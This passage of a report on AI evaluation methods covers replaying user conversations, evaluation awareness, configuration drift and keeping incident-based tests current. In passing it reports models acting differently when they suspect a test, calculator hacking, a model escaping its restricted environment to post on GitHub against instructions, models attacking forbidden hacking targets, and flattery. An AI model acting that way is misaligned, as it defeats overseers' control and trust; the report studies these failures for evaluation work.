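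For its next release, OpenAI switched to comparing a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). If the environment halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad replies about mental health.

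This works only if the environment distorts both models equally, which isn't a safe assumption. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the gap between the app and the API was very different for GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI also set a fairly low bar for significance in the forecasts, using a 10% threshold without correcting for the number of categories.

The environment seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 answered its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, though several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. But OpenAI had changed the replay so much since the previous system card that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. That release therefore lacked the last of the five steps, which makes the result a forecast rather than just another score.

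### Whether a model can tell

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by having GPT-5.2 generate replies in real conversations, replays and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. It classed 5.38% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of the replays and between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests.

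The models' reasoning showed a similar pattern. Explicit mentions of a possible alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, compared with 26.8% of tests designed to elicit scheming.

The traditional tests were easy to spot, though. They included competition mathematics, coding problems and the scheming scenarios, and the copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. They didn't include OpenAI's hard prompts, and OpenAI says that many of its usual evaluations aren't so easy to spot because they also come from real conversations. A bare API test that resends a real user's message might be fairly hard to spot too.

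A replay can also look real but be incomplete. If it leaves out a user's memory profile, the omission may not be visible in the conversation, and the model may have no reason to suspect a test. GPT-5.2's replays looked like ordinary traffic, even though the same study found environment errors large enough to ruin some forecasts.

Newer models may be more likely to suspect that a replayed conversation is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 against 73). The difference was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness,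 so voiced suspicion doesn't explain it, though a model could suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

### Using public conversations instead

Only the company can replay its users' private conversations, but outsiders can try the method on WildChat, the public collection of chats that Wang, Ho and Koyejo used for some of their sock puppets. People agreed to share their conversations with WildChat in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

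Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

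This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that replaying WildChat conversations even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to ChatGPT's. But some predictions missed by much more than the average. Across the five models in the analysis, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat contains very little tool use and few long tasks, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviours most closely tied to them.

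Long, intense conversations are also scarce, so a tester would find few that resemble the divine-messenger incident. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the same full set of safety systems they used for the real rates, which an outsider calling the API can't do. Their graders could also read the models' private reasoning. When graders couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0 times, with a much bigger loss for replies that concealed uncertainty.

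They also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their APIs, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models with invented conversations. This could be a cheap way to compare models across companies. But it is still a bare API evaluation, and in Anthropic's own tests, adding the app's system prompt reversed the order of some of its models.

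### Which product layers come back

A replay restores the conversation prefix, which alone makes it far better than resending a user's last message. The table shows what OpenAI's publications establish about the other layers in its replays of ChatGPT conversations.

| Layer | In the replay |
|---|---|
| Conversation prefix | Present, minus identifying details |
| System prompt | Unclear; the environment is "production-like", with no version given |
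| Personality setting and custom instructions | No mention |
| Memory | No mention |
| Router | Bypassed: the candidate model answers every message |
| Tools | Present, but a known source of error |
| Output filters | Absent from the GPT-5.5 forecasts, included in the WildChat comparison |

Williams and colleagues mention system prompts only as something that changed during the periods they studied, and they don't mention memory or custom instructions. OpenAI may have stored the text from these layers with each conversation, so the replay could have included it. Otherwise, the replay presumably couldn't have fetched a user's memory from their account, because OpenAI had removed the identifiers linking conversations to accounts.

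Some influence would survive even then. If ChatGPT remembered that the user wanted to open a bakery, it may have mentioned the bakery in an earlier reply. That reply is part of the prefix, so the new model would receive the remark without the profile behind it.

Removing personal details can also change the replies. OpenAI suspects that this removal caused some replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts when it replayed conversations with GPT-5.5, and that the effect may have differed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Advice about quitting a job may depend on details that OpenAI removes.

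If the replay does leave memory out, the effect should appear in the environment error, but a small error doesn't mean that memory is harmless. Suppose memory matters in a share *q* of messages and multiplies the rate of bad replies there by *m*. The real rate is then higher than the replay's by a factor of

1 + *q*(*m* − 1)

If memory makes bad replies ten times as common in 2% of messages, the overall rate of bad replies rises by a factor of 1.18. That is about the size of the median error for disallowed content in the GPT-5.6 replay, so the increase could pass as ordinary inaccuracy. OpenAI could detect it by calculating the error separately for accounts with and without memory, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

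Routing is a clearer omission. The June study covers only Thinking models, but when OpenAI introduced the GPT-5 router, it said that a faster model answered most questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about the replies that most people were getting. The router also helps decide which conversations reach a Thinking model, so if OpenAI retrains it, the old prefixes may no longer resemble the conversations the new model receives. A replay could let the router choose the model for each prefix, so that the forecast applies to the product.

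OpenAI has gone much further in recreating the environment of coding tasks, because a coding model's behaviour depends heavily on the files and tools around it. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff, using another model to imitate the tools so that the unreleased model couldn't damage anything. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some live services. They then asked a judge model to tell each real continuation from its replay. The judge mistook the replay for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

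The later replay with GPT-6 Astra also used the real Codex software, with each model's own system prompt. An equivalent replay for ChatGPT would use a saved copy of the memory, custom instructions and system prompt that accompanied each message. Saving this data would raise privacy problems, but it seems technically easier than reconstructing a software project.

### Conversations outside the sample

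The June study left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The GPT-5.6 replay also left out conversations that used more than text. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues held its ChatGPT conversations in temporary chats, so all of them would have been excluded. People may well choose a temporary chat, or opt out of sharing their data, when they want to discuss something painful. If so, the forecasts could be least reliable for these conversations, which matter most.

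The replay also generates only one reply, so like Anthropic's continuation tests on troubling conversations, it can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had been replying from the start. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. The prefix error partly captures this problem, because GPT-5.4's own conversations contained its earlier replies. That error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in many respects, and a model that had changed as much as GPT-4o did in April 2025 might produce a larger error.

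Replaying conversations can also miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold, because one odd reply is easy to overlook. The team searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new types. Assuming it would recognise any type that appeared at least ten times, it could rule out new types that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

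They suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 2% of conversations involve a user in distress, and one in 10,000 of those gets a dangerous reply. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include, on average, 2,000 with a distressed user and 0.2 dangerous replies. A sample of 50,000 taken only from the distressed group would contain five dangerous replies on average. Multiplying the rate in that group by 2% gives its contribution to the overall rate. This method requires a reliable way of finding the risky conversations, and it can't detect a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

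Old conversations also can't include features that didn't exist yet. When OpenAI began rolling out its new memory system in June 2026, conversations from May could have included, at most, what the older system had stored. The same applies to a new tool or a new connection to a user's email. OpenAI runs these replays when it has a new model to test. A replay before each model release would have missed the faults in Claude Code and the instructions that set off Grok's antisemitic posts, because neither came with a new model.

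## Updating the tests when the product changes

Changes to a product can also spoil a test that used to work. An evaluation built from an incident copies the product as it was on one day. If the company later rewrites the system prompt or changes how memory works, the test will keep producing scores, but they will apply to a version that fewer and fewer people use.

### How a test goes stale

In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anyone still pasting that spring's prompt into API calls was giving those models instructions that Claude Code no longer used. Some of the removed text, including instructions on reviewing code and checking finished work, is now in separate files that the model opens when it needs them,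 so a copy of the system prompt no longer contains everything the model might read.

Small edits to the system prompt matter too. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), an outsider's comparison of two versions, counted 7 added and 26 deleted lines and called the changes minor. But the brevity instruction that lowered Claude Code's scores the following April was only two sentences long.

When a company turns memory on by default, a test with memory off still runs and may give the same score as before, but that score now applies to only a few conversations instead of most of them.

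Retired settings are easier to notice. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that tries to turn thinking off in that model, released on 22 September 2026, gets an error. But the default effort fell from high to medium, so a test that had never specified an effort would switch to medium without anyone editing it. Thinking also counts toward the limit on a reply's length. If the limit cuts off a reply about the savings plan before the warning, a grader may count it as a reckless endorsement.

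Removing a setting doesn't necessarily remove its effects. For example, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality. Before testers drop a test written for a removed setting, they should rerun it in the remaining settings.

Grading rules can also go out of date. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 tells Claude to recommend one eating disorder helpline instead of another that has permanently closed. A grader written while the old helpline was open might reward an answer that recommends it and penalise the correct answer.

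### Records and reruns

A tester can prevent much of this by storing the whole configuration with each test, including default settings. Even companies get their own configurations wrong. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, on 3 September 2026 and revised them on 22 September because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

The table suggests what to store and which changes should prompt a rerun.

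| Part of the test | What to store | When to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text and date | After any edit |
| Personality and custom instructions | Exact wording | When the company adds, rewords or retires a setting |
| Memory | The text supplied, its position and the memory system | After a new memory system or a new default |
| Conversation | Every turn | When the app changes how it shortens long chats |
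| Model and reasoning | Exact version, effort and length limit | After a new version, default or routing rule |
| Tools | Descriptions, plus any instructions the model opened | When the company adds, removes or rewrites a tool |
| Servers | Endpoint and time of each request | After changes to hardware or traffic handling |
| Grader | Model, instructions and pass rule | After a change to the grader or the policy behind it |

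The system prompt can contain text that changes daily. Anthropic's includes a placeholder that the app fills with the current date, so a tester who replays a July conversation in December has to choose which date to give the model and record it.

The row on servers comes from an earlier set of faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, starting on 5 August 2025. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, affecting 16% of requests at the worst hour. The bug also affected the API, so the results of a bare API evaluation could have changed even with the same model and prompt.

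Complaints jumped on the day of that change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Testers should also run a small set of tests on a schedule, in case they overlook a change that matters. In a test that sent 300 requests a day, the routing error would have affected about two or three requests at first and 48 at the peak rate. The test would probably have missed the error at first, but it might have caught it at the peak rate if the affected replies were bad enough.

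Reruns are much more informative if the company makes one change at a time. If it introduces a new prompt, a new memory system and a new default effort between two runs, the tester can't tell which of them changed the score. A gradual rollout helps because the old and new versions are both live for a while, so the company can run the same test on each.

### Choosing which configurations to run

Nobody can test every combination of settings. Two system prompts, five personalities, three kinds of memory, four effort levels, custom instructions on or off and tools on or off already give 480 configurations. At 300 replies per configuration, running a single test on all of them would take 144,000 replies.

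A reasonable way to choose is to multiply a configuration's share of use by the severity of the harm and by the highest failure rate that earlier tests leave plausible. Suppose the default settings account for 60% of replies, their failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the harm has a severity of 1. A long memory with a warm personality accounts for 3% of replies, but its failure rate could be as high as 1%, and the harm has a severity of 10 because these users are more vulnerable. The scores are:

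Default settings: 0.60 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0006

Long memory and warm personality: 0.03 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.003

The second configuration gets five times the priority of the first, although it has a twentieth of the use. The severity figures are judgements, and setting the second one at 2 would rank the two configurations equally. Using the highest plausible failure rate also moves untested configurations up the list, because nobody has yet ruled out a high rate for them. The configuration involved in the incident should stay on the list as long as people use it.

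The share of use depends on whether the company counts sessions or messages. Anthropic's memory bug affected Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour, which the company described as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in new ones. One heavy user is weak evidence about everyone else, but people probably send more messages in sessions they keep returning to. If 10% of sessions are of this kind and each contains five times as many messages as each of the others, they account for 36% of all messages. Counting replies makes more sense than counting sessions when the failure rate is also per reply.

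### Bridge runs

When a company launches a new model and a new configuration together, comparing scores from before and after the launch can't separate their effects. A bridge run tests both the old and new models under each configuration, using the same messages and grader.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a similar test. The company gave several models office tasks in email, web browsers and other applications, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the model must ask the user before acting.

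| Tasks with an unintended outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

If a company had replaced Sol with Astra and introduced the policy on the same day, the rate would have fallen by 15.8 points. A tester who changes the model first would attribute 15.4 points of the fall to the model and 0.4 to the policy. A tester who adds the policy first would attribute 10.8 points to the policy and 5.0 to the model. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes prevent many of the same mistakes, and the calculation attributes those to whichever change the tester makes first.

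Users get the policy by default with either model, so the product improved from 8.0% to 3.0%, or 5 points. A test without the policy would have shown a 15.4-point improvement, about three times as large. The results have no margins of error, so the policy's 0.4-point effect on Astra could be due to chance.

Bridge runs are getting harder because companies increasingly write a separate prompt for each model. Older models in Claude Code still get the long prompt, and Anthropic never meant anyone to use them with the new, short one. A tester still needs that combination to work out what the new prompt contributed, but shouldn't present its score as the failure rate of any real product.

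Some combinations of model and setting are impossible. A tester can turn thinking off in Opus 5 but not in Opus 5.5, so a test that depended on this setting can measure only the total change from one product to the next. Old models also become unavailable, so the best time for a bridge run is while both models can still be used, which may be a short period.

### Splitting a change in the product's rate

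A bridge run measures failure rates in particular configurations, but the rate for the whole product, *R*, also depends on how many people use each one. Using *P* for the share of use and *r* for the failure rate, as before, the change in *R* is

Δ*R* = Σ *P*ₙₑw(*c*) × *r*ₙₑw(*c*) − Σ *P*ₒₗd(*c*) × *r*ₒₗd(*c*)

Adding and subtracting Σ *P*ₒₗd(*c*) × *r*ₙₑw(*c*), the rate the new model would have had if use had stayed the same, gives

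Δ*R* = Σ *P*ₒₗd(*c*) × [*r*ₙₑw(*c*) − *r*ₒₗd(*c*)] + Σ [*P*ₙₑw(*c*) − *P*ₒₗd(*c*)] × *r*ₙₑw(*c*)

The first sum is the model's contribution, with usage held at its old pattern. The second is the contribution of the change in usage, given the new model.

In this invented example, a company releases a better model and turns memory on by default:

| | Old share of use | New share of use | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
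|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 20% | 90% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Without memory | 80% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The new model fails half as often in both rows, and a bare test would report that its failure rate had halved. But the rates for the whole product are:

Before: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%

After: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 0.05% = 0.455%

The rate has risen by 0.175 percentage points, or more than 60%. The split shows why:

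Model: 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.14 points

Product: 0.7 × 0.5 + (−0.7) × 0.05 = +0.315 points

The new model did help. With the old one, turning memory on for most people would have pushed the rate to 0.91%.

As with the confirmation policy, the split between product and model depends on the order of calculation. If the company first works out the effect of memory with the old model, the product contributes +0.63 points and the model −0.455, for the same total of 0.175. A company could choose this order to make its model look better, so it should say which order it used and preferably keep using it.

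Outsiders don't know the shares of use, but they can work out how much memory use would cancel the model's improvement. If *m* is the share of use with memory, the new failure rate is 0.05% + 0.45% × *m*, which reaches the old 0.28% when *m* is about 51%. An outsider who had measured the four failure rates and knew the old level of memory use could conclude that the product had become worse if more than about half of its use now involved memory.

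The calculation assumes the rates still apply to people who have moved between configurations. People who chose to turn memory on may have talked about more personal subjects than those who got it by default. If so, the failure rate with memory could fall as the new group arrived, even if the model did not improve.

If the company replaces its memory system at the same time as the model, the tester can count the old and new memory systems as two configurations. But the formula requires the new model's rate with the old memory system, and since no user has that combination, the tester can only get that rate from a bridge run.

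### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing what each line of the prompt contributes by removing it. It also promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, with soak periods in which a new version runs for a while before the company relies on it. More of its staff would use the exact public build.

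Anthropic's promises about prompts cover Claude Code and don't mention the consumer app. The company has tested its recent models with the claude.ai prompt before launch, but hasn't promised to repeat those tests whenever it edits the prompt.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is an interview from July with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on the product. One designated person must approve every change to the system prompt. The team runs public and internal evaluations, which mainly check whether Claude completes coding tasks. When asked whether the team can be sure that a prompt change improves the results, Wu said, "We don't have complete confidence".

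The team was also building evaluations from users' complaints, starting with those it considered most important. Users complained that Claude Code told them to go to sleep, or stopped after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether it should continue. These evaluations also come from incidents, although the incidents are only annoying. When a code change causes an incident, the team also adds the change to a test set for its automated code reviewer.

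This is decent evidence that Anthropic tests its prompt changes, but not that every change gets the full set of evaluations. Anthropic found no measurable loss on coding evaluations after the 80% cut. That result doesn't cover the behaviours in the complaints, or show whether the shorter prompt made Claude more willing to agree with a bad plan.

Evidence that Anthropic kept its other promises is weaker. Wu said the team had gone through every instruction in the prompt and found a few that were right only about 90% of the time, but rereading an instruction doesn't measure the effect of removing it. Neither the interview nor Anthropic's July article mentions soak periods. New features still go to employees first, so many employees presumably spend part of their time on versions the public doesn't have. Anthropic promised only that a larger share of employees would use the public build, and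 gave no figure to check.

A feature reaches the public only if enough employees keep using it. That is a sensible test of whether people like a feature, but OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o also measured what people liked, and the flattering model was still released.

In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It may have done so, since when users complained in spring 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were working normally. But this time the faults were in Claude Code, so checks on the servers couldn't have caught them.

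OpenAI has gone further in turning incidents into tests, though mostly for agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI hadn't anticipated failures like this in its existing evaluations, so it paused staff access to the model and built new evaluations from what had gone wrong. It restored limited access after improving the model and its monitoring.

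OpenAI says that improving the model on these evaluations also made it safer in real use, which is the goal of building evaluations from incidents, but it published no figures. The company also replayed a few of the original situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only some that OpenAI judged minor. The model didn't always repeat its original behaviour, so a replay without a bad action shows little about whether the safeguards would have stopped one.

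The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test that OpenAI built after its models accidentally carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. With production safeguards off and effort at maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it had not trained Astra specifically for this test.

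But the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra a different set of simulated hacking exercises. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. Even so, its perfect score on the test built from an incident didn't rule out similar behaviour in a slightly different situation. A tester with the savings conversation should also try other plans, sums of money and ways of asking.

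### Fixed tests, current tests and retirement

A test that never changes makes it easy to compare this year's model with last year's, but it gradually stops resembling the product. Updating the test makes it match the product better, but the old and new scores are then no longer comparable. OpenAI warns that its scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data change. It reruns older models on the current tests, although it sometimes uses later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

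The best compromise is to run the old and new versions of a test side by side for a while. OpenAI did this with HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 95.5 on one older variant, while the score on the newer HealthBench Professional rose from 60.5 to 64.7. The older variant showed no progress between the two models, but including it let readers compare them with models that had taken only the old test.

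Tests built from past incidents are biased in favour of new models. Suppose two models each fail 5 questions out of 100, but not the same 5. On a test made from the older model's failures, the older model would score 0 out of 5 and the newer one 5 out of 5, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI expects older models to do worse on its jailbreak tests, which try to trick models into giving harmful help, because attackers designed the prompts to beat those models. Testers can reduce the bias by adding the new model's failures and running both models on the larger set.

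Another OpenAI test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. It measures whether a new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error at all, since the model could avoid the old mistake but make a new one. For the savings conversation, a tester could similarly record whether the model endorses the plan and, separately, whether it gives any other dangerous advice.

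It makes sense to retire a test when nobody can run its configuration or a fair approximation of it, or when the company has good reason to stop treating the behaviour as a failure. A test that has leaked into a model's training data also needs replacing, since the model may have learned the answers. For this reason, OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from a separate attacker that it never used for training.

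A perfect score is a weaker reason to retire a test. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack the model, because recent models had almost no room to improve on them. That's reasonable for tests meant to measure progress. But a test built from a serious incident can also detect the behaviour's return, and running it 300 times at each major release is a small burden compared with missing that return.

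Old faults can come back when a fix is removed. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because its servers sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the options. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug. A company should keep the test for a fault at least as long as the fix, and run it when removing the fix. The same applies to prompts. Many of the lines Anthropic cut from Claude Code's prompt had been there to prevent bad outcomes, such as deleted files, so the cut was a good time to rerun whatever tests had led the company to add them.

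### What outside testers need

Outsiders can't maintain tests like these without knowing when a product has changed. Anthropic's public log of its claude.ai prompts is a good start, but it omits Claude Code's prompt and tool descriptions. Willison has to intercept the program's traffic to read them. In the July interview, he asked for Anthropic to publish them, and Wu said she would note the request.

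A more useful log would also cover memory systems, default settings, routing and how the app shortens long conversations, and would record when each rollout began and finished. Companies may not want to publish every safety rule, since people could use the details to get round them. They could still announce only that a rule had changed, which would be enough to trigger a rerun of the tests.

Users' own records can fill some gaps. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code, which InfoQ described, relied on thousands of saved session files from before and after the product got worse. But a consumer chat transcript usually lacks the configuration behind each reply. A company could label every reply with a short code that identifies the configuration without revealing it. Two users with different codes would then know that they weren't testing the same product.

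Outsiders also need API endpoints that match the app. One should stay fixed so that old results remain reproducible. Another should follow the current product, with the same system prompt and routing and a choice of memory profiles, and report which model answered. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate that model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. The same happens to users, so a test of the product should include these refusals and switches, but a score that combines two models is a poor measure of either.

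Some of these organisations also withheld their private test prompts because Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. A company has legitimate reasons to keep such records, including catching misuse. But testers risk having their questions end up in training data, so they would need a firm agreement that this won't happen.

Test accounts would be most useful for testing memory. A tester could load an invented profile, run a conversation, restore the account to its earlier state and repeat the conversation. The synthetic profiles that Wang, Ho and Koyejo requested would suit this, and no real user would have to share their history. However, the company would know which accounts were tests and might treat them differently, even by accident, for example by giving them new features late. Testers could check for this by occasionally running a few harmless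 prompts in volunteers' ordinary accounts and comparing the replies with those from the test accounts.
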